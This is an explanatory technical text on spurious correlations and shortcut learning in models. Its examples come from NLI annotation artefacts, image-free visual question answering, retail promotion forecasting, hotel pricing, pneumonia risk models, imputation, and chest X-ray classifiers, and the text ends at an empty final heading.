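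Making a model ignore one spurious cue can make it more vulnerable to another. Suppose, hypothetically, that a car's shape adds 1.5 to the score for the right answer, and the background and the object each add 1 if they match and subtract 1 if they don't. The model is right when the total is positive. If a developer makes the model ignore the background, and training compensates by raising the object's weight to 1.6, a mismatched object lowers the total to -0.1. The model now gets images with a matching background and a mismatched object wrong, though it used to score them at 1.5.

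| Group | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Both match | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| Only the background conflicts | 1.5 | 3.1 |
| Only the object conflicts | 1.5 | −0.1 |
| Both conflict | −0.5 | −0.1 |

The model now misclassifies an urban car next to a cow even on an urban street, where the background used to be enough to correct the prediction. The lowest score has improved slightly, from −0.5 to −0.1.

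Alavi (2026) proves in *Peel, Don't Whack* that this pattern is general in a simplified linear model. Neutralising more of the shortcuts never lowers accuracy in the worst group, but it can lower accuracy in other groups. Alavi found the same pattern in deep networks on artificial and real images. Anyone who checks only worst-group accuracy could therefore miss the losses in other groups, while someone who checks only the object could conclude that the fix had failed.

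### "Nobody" means contradiction

Text datasets contain a different kind of artefact, which comes from the habits of the people who write them. One example is natural language inference, the task in MultiNLI. Each item is a premise followed by a hypothesis, labelled as entailment (the hypothesis follows from the premise), contradiction or neutral. For the premise "A dog runs in a field", the hypothesis "An animal is outside" is an entailment.

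The Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI) has about 550,000 training pairs. Its premises are photo captions, and paid annotators wrote the hypotheses to fit each label. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) showed that words such as "nobody" and "no" strongly predict contradiction, while general words such as "animal" and "outdoors" predict entailment.

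The hypothesis-only test measures how much annotators' habits reveal about the labels. Researchers train a model on the hypotheses and labels without the premises, which should make the task impossible, and then compare its accuracy with chance. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (Román Jaimes, December 2025) repeated the test on SNLI with ELECTRA-Small, a small language model. The model scored 61.6% on the hypotheses alone, where chance is 33.3%, and 89.4% with both sentences.

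Román Jaimes also counted which two-word phrases go with which label in the training set.

| Phrase in the hypothesis | Usual label | Occurrences | Share with that label |
|---|---|---|---|
| "nobody is" | Contradiction | 1,784 | 100% |
| "is sleeping" | Contradiction | 3,737 | 86% |
| "a cat" | Contradiction | 1,718 | 85% |
| "is outdoors" | Entailment | 1,554 | 88% |
| "an animal" | Entailment | 1,185 | 83% |
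| "tall human" | Neutral | 587 | 100% |

An annotator who has to write hundreds of sentences will find shortcuts. The quickest way to contradict "A boy in a large pool" is to write "Nobody is in a pool". Replacing "dog" with "animal" safely produces an entailment, and adding a detail that can't be inferred from the caption, such as somebody's height, produces a neutral sentence.

### What a model could use and what it does use

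The hypothesis-only score of 61.6% measures how well a model could do without the premise, not how a model that has both sentences reaches its answers. Román Jaimes therefore goes too far in arguing that it should replace 33.3% as the baseline because any accuracy between the two probably comes from spurious correlations. As with cows that all stand on grass, the 1,784 training hypotheses with "nobody is" include no conflicting examples, so they can't distinguish a model that reasons from one that only looks for "nobody".

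To make conflicting examples, Román Jaimes had a language model rewrite the premises of 468 validation pairs so that the label changed while the hypothesis stayed the same. Two language models had to approve each rewrite. A model that ignores the premise gives the same answer to both versions, so it can't get both right. ELECTRA-Small, given both premise and hypothesis, got 81.6% of the individual answers right but got both versions right in only 63.5% of cases.

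These figures imply that the model got exactly one version right in about 36% of cases and neither right in almost none. This pattern would be expected if the model often stuck to the answer the hypothesis suggested. But the rewritten premises may also be harder, or wrongly labelled, since language models supplied and checked the labels. Román Jaimes also chose hypotheses with the most predictive phrases, so the 36% does not apply to SNLI as a whole. Further training on a mix of rewritten and ordinary pairs raised the share of cases with both versions right to 81.0%, but lowered ordinary accuracy by one point.

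A model may leave an artefact unused for several reasons. It may have learned the core feature in earlier training, as the network in the horse study perhaps had. The artefact may be too faint or too variable, or it may occur mainly on easy records, where Mulchandani and Kim found that even a planted line had much less effect. *UNMASK* therefore tests separately whether a pattern correlates with the label and whether the classifier uses it. A language model proposes surface patterns as small programs, and a statistical test keeps the ones that correlate with the label. The method then edits each remaining pattern out of the text and counts it as a shortcut only if the classifier's prediction changes.

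An image of a carton still shows a carton after its watermark is removed, but removing "nobody" from a sentence changes its meaning, so a good model should change its answer. Keeping the hypothesis and editing the premise, as Román Jaimes did, is therefore a better test of negation words than deleting them.

### Questions about missing pictures

Researchers can run a similar test on models that answer questions about pictures by leaving out the picture. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Mirage*, a Stanford University preprint, with Gemini-3-Pro, Gemini-2.5-Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5. They gave each model the questions from six benchmarks without mentioning that the pictures were missing. The models kept 70–80% of their normal accuracy on average. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical ones towards the top.

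These percentages are too high as a measure of what the text gives away, because they include lucky guesses. One of the benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consists of 430 yes-or-no questions about medical scans, and a coin would get half of them right. A fairer measure subtracts the accuracy expected by chance, c, from both scores:

$$\text{share kept above chance}=\frac{\text{accuracy without pictures}-c}{\text{accuracy with pictures}-c}$$

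Asadi and colleagues give exact counts for two medical benchmarks with five options per question, so c is 20%. MicroVQA has questions about microscope images, and MedXpertQA-MM has expert-level medical questions.

| Benchmark | Model | With pictures | Without pictures | Share kept | Share kept above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 71% | 57% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 63.5% | 44.9% | 71% | 57% |
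| MicroVQA | Gemini-3-Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 47% | 25% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 67% | 52% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 75% | 64% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini-3-Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 49% | 31% |

The corrected shares are lower but still substantial. The counts also conflict with the paper's claim that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without pictures exceeded the extra accuracy that pictures brought. For Gemini-3-Pro on MicroVQA, the pictures added 36.7 points to a score of 32.1%, and the claim also narrowly fails on MedXpertQA-MM. (The counts may come from a separate run.)

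Annotators' habits are only one possible source of these scores. A model may know which diseases are common, or may have seen the questions in its training text. Mentioning the benchmark's name raised Gemini-3-Pro's accuracy, which suggests the model had learned something about the benchmark. GPT-5.1 did worse in most categories when the researchers told it the picture was missing and asked it to guess, so a test that asks for guesses may underestimate how well a model can infer the answers from the text.

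The closest equivalent of the hypothesis-only test used ReXVQA, a benchmark of about 696,000 questions on chest X-rays. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on 100,000 of its questions and answers, without any X-rays. On held-out questions, it beat all the leading models they compared it with, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The underlying language model was released about nine months before ReXVQA, so it is unlikely to have seen the questions before this training. This is strong evidence that many answers can be inferred from the benchmark's text alone, but it doesn't show that the larger models use the same cues.

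When asked 200 questions with no picture attached, the models also gave confident visual details more than 60% of the time on average, including a licence plate number and a diagnosis of stroke. The preprint had not been peer reviewed when Live Science's *AI 'mirages' mean tools used to analyze medical scans could fabricate their findings* reported on it.

Asadi and colleagues propose cleaning a benchmark by removing every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the picture. This removed about three-quarters of the questions from three benchmarks, but many of those would have been removed even if the models had only guessed. If three models guess independently among five options, at least one is right on 1 − 0.8³ of the questions, or 49%.

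After cleaning, GPT-5.1's accuracy on MicroVQA with pictures fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, which is below chance. The score is this low partly because the method keeps only questions that the model got wrong without the picture. If the model gives the same answer with the picture, it will be wrong again. Asadi and colleagues therefore recommend using the cleaned scores only to compare the models that took part in the cleaning. They also say they are not claiming that models never use images.

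### Recognising a dataset from a model

If annotators' habits differ between datasets, the associations a model learns might reveal which dataset it was trained on. Gobeajă, Hodoroagă and colleagues (2026) tested this in *idSCD* with text classifiers built on a 14-million-parameter language model.

Inside such a classifier, each keyword u has a list of numbers e_u, and each class y has another list w_y. The cosine of the angle between the two lists measures how closely the model associates the keyword with the class. The method subtracts the keyword's lowest value over all the classes:

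$$C_{u,y}=\cos(e_u,w_y)-\min_{y'}\cos(e_u,w_{y'})$$

The full table of these values is the model's fingerprint. To find out whether a model's training data included a certain dataset, an auditor trains a reference model on that dataset alone and calculates the correlation between the two models' fingerprints.

Gobeajă and colleagues tried this on emotion-recognition datasets, English texts by native speakers of five other languages, and medical abstracts. They measured the probability that a case in which the model had trained on the dataset would score higher than one in which it had not. This probability was 0.98 on the emotion datasets, about 8% better than the best rival method. The method led by more than 60% on the medical abstracts but was about 3% behind the best rival on the texts by non-native speakers.

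The medical result deserves much less weight, because Gobeajă and colleagues made those five datasets by sorting one collection into different topics, so a fingerprint could reflect the subject matter rather than any artefact. The same problem affects the other groups to some extent, because the fingerprint includes every association between keywords and classes, even legitimate ones such as the link between "furious" and anger.

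The method may also use information that an auditor would not have. It appears to take each model's keywords from that model's own training text and to enter zeros for keywords missing from it. If so, the pattern of zeros alone would reveal something about which datasets the model trained on. The auditor also needs access to the model's weights, and the method can report a match when the model trained only on a very similar dataset.

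## Case studies of business and patient records: promotions, prices and missing values

In business and patient records, the rows that mislead a model are often accurate, and they may be the rows its users care about most. In image classification, users have no need for artefacts such as the tag under the horse or the watermark on the carton.

### A promotion in December

Suppose a shop sells 100 packets of coffee a week, except in four December weeks when it runs a promotion and sells 300. A model that has the month as a feature, but not the promotion, fits these records perfectly by adding 200 packets to its forecast for each December week. If the shop moves the promotion to March the next year, the forecast will be 200 packets too high in each December week and 200 too low in each promoted week.

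An analyst who notices the four odd weeks might delete them as outliers. This fixes the December forecast, as long as the model then treats December like any other month. But during the next promotion, the shop will sell 200 packets a week more than forecast, because the analyst deleted its only data on promotions.

The obvious alternative is a flag, a feature that is 1 in promoted weeks and 0 in all others. The model becomes:

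$$\text{sales}=100+a\cdot\text{December}+b\cdot\text{promotion}$$

The two features are equal in every training record, so any weights a and b that add up to 200 fit perfectly. A slight penalty on the sum of squared weights would set both to 100. Separating the two effects requires a record in which the features differ, such as a promoted week in June or a December week at the normal price.

| Treatment of the promoted weeks | December week, no promotion (true sales 100) | March week, promotion (true sales 300) |
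|---|---|---|
| Month only | 300 | 100 |
| Promoted weeks deleted | 100 | 100 |
| Month and flag | 200 | 200 |
| Month and flag, plus one promoted week in June | 100 | 300 |

As with the cows on grass, a test set drawn from the same records would not expose the fault in the first row.

Promotions also affect the weeks that follow, because customers use up what they have stored. If sales drop to 76 packets a week in the first two weeks of a four-week January, the average for the month is 88. A model whose only input is the month then forecasts 12 packets too few for each week of the next January. After the March promotion, it forecasts 24 too many a week.

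Many shops use a simpler method, exponential smoothing, which keeps a running level and moves it part of the way towards each new week's sales. If the level moves 30% of the way each time, four weeks of selling 300 packets raise it from 100 to 252. The method then forecasts 252 packets for the first week of January, when the shop sells 76. Two weeks later sales are back to 100, but the forecast is still 162.

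### Forecasts before, during and after promotions

Hewage, Perera and Bandara (2025), in *Enhancing Demand Forecasting in Retail*, tested forecasting methods on all three phases of this cycle. Their data covered 55 products in 75 stores of an American retailer, with 3,364 sales histories of 156 weeks each. They fitted the methods on the first 130 weeks and tested them on the last 26.

| Category | Normal weekly sales | During a promotion | After a promotion |
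|---|---|---|---|
| Cereal | 41.6 | 103.2 | 37.5 |
| Frozen pizza | 18.3 | 60.5 | 14.0 |
| Oral hygiene | 12.9 | 30.5 | 8.1 |
| Snacks | 29.8 | 62.6 | 22.4 |

The methods included exponential smoothing and base-lift, a benchmark that retailers often use. Base-lift applies exponential smoothing to normal weeks only, then adds the product's average lift for a promoted week or subtracts its average dip for a week just after a promotion. Hewage and colleagues also tried three methods that combine many decision trees (LightGBM, XGBoost and random forest) and two kinds of neural network. They ran all five with and without a label for the phase of the cycle. Even without the label, the models' inputs included the price, the size of the discount and whether the shop was displaying or advertising the product.

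The error measure in the table is the mean absolute scaled error, which is a method's average error divided by that of a naive forecast that repeats the previous week's sales. Lower values are better. The figures are best compared within a column because the scale seems to differ between phases. The last column gives the average forecast for the weeks after a promotion, relative to normal demand. Actual sales in those weeks were 24% below normal.

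| Method | Normal weeks | Promoted weeks | Weeks after | Forecast for weeks after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential smoothing | 1.15 | 1.41 | 0.84 | +37% |
| Base-lift | 0.71 | 0.98 | 0.26 | −26% |
| LightGBM, no phase label | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.41 | −1% |
| LightGBM, phase label | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.28 | −23% |
| XGBoost, no phase label | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.59 | +20% |
| XGBoost, phase label | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.34 | −21% |
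| Random forest, no phase label | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.52 | +8% |
| Random forest, phase label | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.31 | −19% |
| DeepAR (neural network), phase label | 1.30 | 1.24 | 0.74 | +47% |

The first two rows are the study's closest approach to a controlled comparison. In normal weeks, base-lift is exponential smoothing with promotions removed from the history, and its error was 0.71, compared with 1.15 when they were left in. The promoted weeks had therefore probably made the forecasts for normal weeks less accurate, as in the coffee example.

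The phase label made almost no difference to the tree methods during promotions, presumably because they already had the discount as an input. It helped a lot in the weeks afterwards, when the price was back to normal and no other feature marked the week as unusual.

That second result is probably too good. Hewage and colleagues took the promoted weeks from the retailer's calendar, but they identified the weeks after a promotion by comparing actual sales with normal demand. They seem to have done this before setting the test weeks aside. If so, the label shows that sales were low in the week being forecast, which a shop could not know in advance. The rule also exaggerates the average dip, because it leaves out weeks after a promotion in which sales held up. The results for the tree methods without the label are a better guide to how they would perform in practice, and these methods still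 beat exponential smoothing in all three phases.

A label for the promotion phase helps only if the method can use it properly. When Hewage and colleagues gave the phase to a version of exponential smoothing, its error fell from 1.41 to 1.03 in promoted weeks but rose from 0.84 to 1.06 in the weeks after.

An earlier study of a European grocer, *SKU demand forecasting in the presence of promotions* (2009), reached a partly different conclusion. (An SKU, or stock-keeping unit, is a single product as the shop counts it.) The study compared forecasting techniques of increasing complexity, using different input features and data from one product or many. Regression trees with features built from the sales and promotion histories were substantially more accurate during promotions. Simple methods did very well in periods without promotions, but in the American data they did badly in normal weeks.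 Hewage and colleagues attribute such errors to uncleaned sales histories, which make simple methods overestimate sales in normal weeks.

Neither study solves the December problem. Hewage and colleagues left holidays out of their models, partly because weekly data made it hard to match promotions to the calendar. They note that promotions often coincide with holidays.

### Cleaning, flagging or modelling separately

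A shop can handle an atypical record by replacing the value with a normal one, keeping the value and adding a flag, or estimating the size of the unusual effect in a separate model.

Whether a shop cleans an unusual sales record or keeps it with a flag should depend on whether it will know about the next such event in advance. If three coaches of tourists stop outside without warning, a "coaches" flag is useless to the forecaster, who can't fill it in for next week, so cleaning the record loses little. The shop plans its own promotions and can flag them months ahead, so it should keep those records. A zero caused by a broken till is an artefact, so the shop should correct it or mark the value as unknown.

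In the American study, base-lift needed 517 minutes of computing, plus time to clean the data, while LightGBM needed about one minute.

Commercial software often combines the approaches. Oracle's *Sales & Promo Method* first corrects the sales history for outliers, events and days when the shop ran out of stock. It then estimates the underlying demand, the seasonal pattern and the lift from promotions, and multiplies them. For the coffee, this should give 100 × 1 × 3 = 300 in a promoted March week.

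The method typically requires at least two years of history, but two years of data can't separate the effect of a promotion from that of the season if both promotions were in December. The method will then probably attribute the increase in sales to whichever effect it estimates first. It also assumes that the effects multiply. If a busy season alone raises sales from 100 packets to 150 and a promotion normally triples sales, the forecast for a promotion in the busy season is 450 packets, whereas adding the promotion's usual 200 extra packets gives 350. The shop can't tell which forecast is right unless it has run promotions in both busy and quiet seasons.

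### Hotels that charge more when they are busy

Prices can mislead a model even when no record looks unusual. Hotel managers raise prices when demand is high, so full hotels and high prices go together in the records. A model that uses price to predict bookings will wrongly learn that raising prices increases bookings.

Suppose a hotel with 50 rooms sells 40 − p/4 of them on a quiet night and 70 − p/4 on a busy one, where p is the price in euros. The manager charges €80 on quiet nights and sells 20 rooms, and charges €140 on busy nights and sells 35. A line fitted to these records rises by one room for every extra €4, although raising the price by €4 on either kind of night would lose one room.

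The line predicts bookings perfectly as long as the manager keeps setting prices the same way. If he trusts it and charges €140 on a quiet night, he expects to sell 35 rooms and take €4,900, but he sells five and takes €700, less than half of the €1,600 he used to take. Deleting the busy nights would not help, because the remaining nights all have the same price.

Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner, in *Demand Estimation Using Managerial Responses to Automated Price Recommendations*, cite the economist Susan Athey on this pattern. In a *Science* article quoted by The Living Library, Athey warns of gaps "between making a prediction and making a decision". The correlation between price and sales is harmless for predicting how full the hotel will be next Saturday, but misleading for deciding what to charge.

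Garcia and colleagues studied about 60,000 bookings at nine European hotels over 14 months. The hotels used software that recommended prices, and the managers followed its recommendations closely but late. This delay lets researchers separate the effect of price from the effect of demand. In the example, demand for a night rises while the price is still €80, and the hotel sells 50 rooms. After the manager raises the price to €140, it sells 35. Demand is the same at both prices, so the drop of 15 rooms measures the effect of the €60 increase.

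Too few people booked around any one price change for this simple comparison to be precise, so Garcia and colleagues used all the bookings and controlled for the recommended price and many other variables. Their method assumes that the software company knows everything about demand that the manager knows. If a manager hears about a large wedding and raises the price without telling the company, the effect of the price is again mixed with the wedding's effect on demand.

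### Pneumonia and asthma

Doctors' decisions can mislead a medical model in the same way. In the mid-1990s, a large American project compared machine-learning methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die. The aim was to admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a patient who died above one who survived.

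Another method in the project produced readable rules, including one that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, explain that the pattern was real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with a history of asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died at a lower rate than pneumonia patients in general. A model that used the pattern to send asthma patients home would have deprived them of the treatment that lowered their risk.

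The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the asthma pattern, and chose logistic regression for use on patients. The regression model had learned the pattern too, but they could correct it by changing one weight. They could have repaired the networks for asthma as well, but they were worried because they could not find out what else the networks had learned.

Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets with a model that is easier to inspect. It had 14,199 patients, of whom 10.86% died, and 46 features. The model adds up a separate curve f for each feature:

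$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta_0+f_1(x_1)+f_2(x_2)+\cdots+f_{46}(x_{46})$$

Here p is the probability of death, and plotting each term as a curve shows how its feature changes the risk. The full model, which also has ten terms for pairs of features, had an AUC of 0.857, slightly better than the 0.843 of logistic regression. It again scored asthma as protective, along with chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients too received earlier or more aggressive care. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an AAAS conference abstract on the work, the researchers say they believe the 1990s network had also learned the pattern for chest pain. Nobody noticed, because the rule-based method had produced no rule about it.

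*Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022) points out that using these patterns improves a model's score on a test set drawn from the same hospitals, and that the unrepaired model works well for health insurers. Insurers want to predict how patients will do under the usual care, so the asthma association isn't spurious for that purpose.

Repairing the model for use in treatment decisions is harder than finding the fault. One can set the asthma curve to zero, which treats asthma as irrelevant, or have a doctor redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. But the doctor cannot estimate the right height for the new curve from the records, because they contain few or no asthma patients who were treated at home. Removing the asthma feature and retraining the model may not work either. Caruana and colleagues warn that removing a feature changes the curves of those correlated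 with it, so wheezing or chronic lung disease, for example, can take over some of asthma's effect. They also mention recording every asthma patient as having died, but note that this confuses care with death.

The asthma curve shows that models fitted to these records can learn that asthma is protective, but it is weaker evidence of why. The 46 features cover the patient's history, examination, laboratory tests and chest X-ray, but not the treatment, so the explanation rests on knowledge of how the hospitals worked. Caruana's slides (2017) add that people with asthma often seek care sooner. If intensive care explains the low death rate, an asthma patient who is sent home loses all of the protection, but if asthma patients arrive at an earlier stage of the illness, some of their lower risk remains wherever doctors treat them.

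Deciding between the two would require comparing equally ill asthma patients who did and did not go to intensive care. The hotel managers' delays happened to provide this kind of comparison, but nothing did so here. A single case also can't show how common such patterns are in hospital data. The project never used the neural networks on patients, so the number of patients this pattern would have harmed is unknown.

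### Missing values in risk curves

The same pneumonia records contained a fault that had nothing to do with treatment. For 91% of patients the heart rate was zero, which meant that nobody had measured it or that somebody had assumed it was normal. Chen, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data*, examined the resulting risk curve with a similar additive model. (Caruana is an author of both papers, so the second is not an independent check of the first.)

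No patient had a recorded heart rate between 38 and 125, the range that includes nearly all healthy adults. The model filled this gap with a flat line between the scores for very low and very high rates, which belong to seriously ill patients. It therefore added 0.22 to the risk score of anyone in the normal range, while a heart rate of zero lowered the score by 0.04. For a patient at the average risk of 10.86%, these scores correspond to risks of about 13.2% and 10.5%. Replacing a zero with a healthy patient's measured rate of 80 would therefore raise the predicted risk of death by about a quarter.

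This does no harm as long as every hospital keeps entering zero for normal heart rates. Chen and colleagues repaired the model by lowering the curve between 38 and 125 to about its level at zero. They expect other types of model to make the same error, since most would fill the gap from the values on either side.

Filling missing values with the average, a common form of imputation, causes a different fault. In MIMIC-II, a set of intensive-care records, 60% of patients had no value for the P/F ratio, which measures how well the lungs pass oxygen into the blood. Doctors can pinch a patient's fingertip and skip the measurement if the colour returns quickly. Someone had filled the gaps with 323.6, the average of the measured patients. Chen and colleagues regard 323.6 as a sign of poor lung function and values near 1,000 as healthy.

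The risk curve falls sharply at about 323 and rises again just after it, because most of the patients recorded there are healthy patients whose ratio nobody measured. Suppose they make up 60% of all patients and have a 5% risk of death, and another 1% have a true ratio near 323 and a 20% risk. The average risk there is (60 × 5 + 1 × 20)/61, or 5.2%. Predicting this average barely reduces the model's overall accuracy, but it underestimates the seriously ill patients' risk by a factor of about four. Redrawing the curve can't fix this, because both groups have the same recorded value and no single risk estimate is right for both.

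More advanced imputation can be worse. Chen and colleagues tried a random forest, which predicts each missing value from the patient's other features, and a nearest-neighbour method, which averages the values of similar patients. Both filled in ratios well below 1,000, spread from 0 to 800. This lowers the predicted risk for many more of the patients who have poor lungs, without an obvious dip at one value. The filled-in ratios are probably low because both methods learn from measured patients, whom doctors measured because they looked ill. But the true values of the missing ratios are unknown, so the claim that they should be near 1,000 depends on the account of doctors' habits.

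Chen and colleagues also automated the search for dips and spikes at the average. For three neighbouring points of equal width on a curve, the sharpness of the bend is proportional to:

$$f_{k+1}-2f_k+f_{k-1}$$

The bend is zero on a straight stretch and 1.4 if the three heights are 0.3, −0.4 and 0.3. Their detector marks the most extreme 5% or so of bends and reports a feature if one of these bends is at the feature's average value. It reported four of the 13 continuous features in MIMIC-II, including one whose spike the researchers had not noticed by eye. They had no independent record of which imputations were harmful, so they couldn't measure how often the detector is right. The detector would also miss the damage from the random forest, because that damage is not concentrated at the average.

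Whether a value is missing can be informative. Chen and colleagues trained models to use the rest of a patient's record to predict which values were missing, and the AUC for sodium was at least 0.98. Missing sodium values were predictable because laboratories measure bilirubin as part of a panel of tests that always includes sodium, so a patient with a bilirubin result has a sodium result too. Doctors also seemed less likely to order a urea test for patients with a normal temperature.

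For the P/F ratio, Chen and colleagues recommend a code that no real measurement can have, such as −1, to keep unmeasured patients apart from those with a true ratio of 323. *The Challenge of Imputation in Explainable Artificial Intelligence Models* (2019) suggests a similar alternative, a feature that records whether a test result is present, but expects such models to be less accurate in most cases than models with imputed values. Both solutions, like the clinic's −1 for a skipped blood test, let the model use the doctor's decision not to test as evidence of health. At a hospital that tests everyone, the model has to rely on what it learned from the patients doctors thought ill enough to test.

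## Tests in new settings: medical images and recordings

A model that depends on one hospital's habits should do worse at a hospital with different habits. Researchers have tested this with models trained on medical images. Doctors can't inspect a readable curve for each feature in these models. Researchers have also compared only patients who are alike in other respects, edited the images, and trained models to predict things that the images should not reveal. Each of these tests can expose a shortcut, but a change in the score usually has other possible explanations.

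### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the American National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The share labelled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. The table gives each neural network's AUC for telling X-rays with pneumonia from those without.

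| Training X-rays | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on NIH | Tested on both together | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.695 | 0.750 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.805 | 0.733 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on a mixture of their X-rays, but only 0.805 and 0.733 on each hospital's X-rays separately. The mixture is easier because knowing the hospital gives away much of the answer. Suppose a model recognises only the hospital and gives every Mount Sinai X-ray the same high score and every NIH X-ray the same low one. If a is the share of the pneumonia X-rays that come from Mount Sinai, and b is the share of the other X-rays that do, then counting ties as half gives:

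$$\mathrm{AUC}=a(1-b)+\tfrac12\big[ab+(1-a)(1-b)\big]=\frac{1+a-b}{2}$$

In the mixed test set, a is about 0.92 and b is about 0.20, so the AUC is 0.86. Zech and colleagues tried this rule, which does not use the images, and got an AUC of 0.861.

The network scored 0.815 in Indiana, well below its internal score of 0.931 but above its score within either of its own hospitals. The drop therefore mostly reflects an inflated internal score rather than a loss of skill in a new place.

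Networks can easily tell where an X-ray comes from. Zech and colleagues trained one to do this, and it correctly identified the source of 99.95% of the NIH X-rays and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai ones. It used the metal tokens that technicians place in the image to mark left or right. Cropping out the tokens would not have hidden the source, because on average 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify it with at least 95% certainty.

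The problem can also occur when a network is trained and tested at a single hospital. Another network identified whether portable X-rays came from Mount Sinai's inpatient wards or its emergency department, with no errors in 6,254 images. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency X-rays were stored with inverted colours, which the researchers noticed only when they inspected the images manually. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%).

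To test whether networks use such differences, Zech and colleagues drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, but the split of these cases between the hospitals varied. The third column below shows the formula's result for each split.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC from the hospital alone | Internal test | Indiana |
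|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The uneven splits raised the internal scores, as one would expect if the networks used the hospital as a shortcut. The evidence that these splits also harmed performance in Indiana is weaker. Indiana had only 39 X-rays with pneumonia, so the 95% confidence interval for the lowest score there (0.552 to 0.730) overlaps the one for the balanced set (0.645 to 0.819).

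### COVID-19 and healthy X-rays from different sources

In 2020, several groups reported that neural networks could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, noticed that many of these groups had taken their positive X-rays from one source and their negative ones from another. A network could therefore use any difference between the sources to predict the diagnosis.

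DeGrave and colleagues rebuilt a collection of this kind. Its 408 positive X-rays, from 262 patients, came from figures in scientific papers and other online sources, and its 112,120 negative X-rays came from the NIH. They assembled a second collection from the region of Valencia in Spain, with 1,596 positive X-rays from 1,015 patients and 96,270 negative ones from 63,939 patients.

Networks trained on the first collection did well on held-back X-rays from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on the Spanish ones. Networks trained on the Spanish X-rays also did much worse on the other collection, even though their positive and negative training images came from the same region. In *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021) likewise found that models had high accuracy on sources they had seen in training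 and poor accuracy on new ones.

DeGrave and colleagues checked several other explanations for the gap. Simpler models showed the same gap, so the size of the network did not cause it. X-rays in scientific papers may also show clearer signs of disease than those of ordinary patients who test positive, but the gap remained when they counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it.

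The researchers concluded that only a minority of the networks' performance came from genuine signs of disease. Half of the performance disappeared in the new setting, and some of the rest might come from shortcuts that work in both collections. For example, networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam (front to back or back to front) at both new and familiar hospitals. The conclusion is plausible, but it assumes that all of the lost performance came from shortcuts. The networks' ability to recognise a patient's sex also doesn't show that they used it to detect COVID-19.

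### Other reasons for a fall

Accuracy can fall in an external test even if the model uses no artefact, because patients, disease and labels also differ between hospitals. In the pneumonia study, the patients' average age was 63 at Mount Sinai and 47 at the NIH. Most of the Mount Sinai X-rays were portable scans of inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, whereas Indiana's were all of outpatients. Mount Sinai's labels counted pneumonia as present even when a radiologist mentioned it only as a possibility.

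Comparing two networks on the same test set gives a rough idea of how much these differences matter. The Mount Sinai network scored 0.802 on Mount Sinai X-rays and 0.717 on NIH ones, a drop of 0.085. But the NIH's own network scored only 0.750 on the NIH X-rays, which suggests that they are harder to classify and that this accounts for about 0.05 of the drop. The NIH network's score fell from 0.750 to 0.695 at Mount Sinai, where the local network scored 0.802, so harder X-rays can't explain that fall. An artefact is one possible cause, but a network trained mostly on mild cases may also not have learned to recognise severe ones.

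A model's score can also fall without a change of hospital. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, trained a COVID-19 model on X-rays collected up to February 2021 from a set of 9,860 patients at one institution. Its AUC was 0.76 on held-back patients from that set but 0.67 on X-rays collected up to January 2022 from a second set of 5,893 patients at the same institution. The disease and its treatment changed a lot over that period.

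Even a model that passes an external test may be unsound. Doctors everywhere treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, a tube that is clearly visible on an X-ray. A model that detects the drain may do well at every hospital but miss the untreated patients in an emergency department, who most need the diagnosis. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) reports that performance on two public X-ray collections fell when the researchers excluded images with drains.

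### Changing only the pairing of machine and disease

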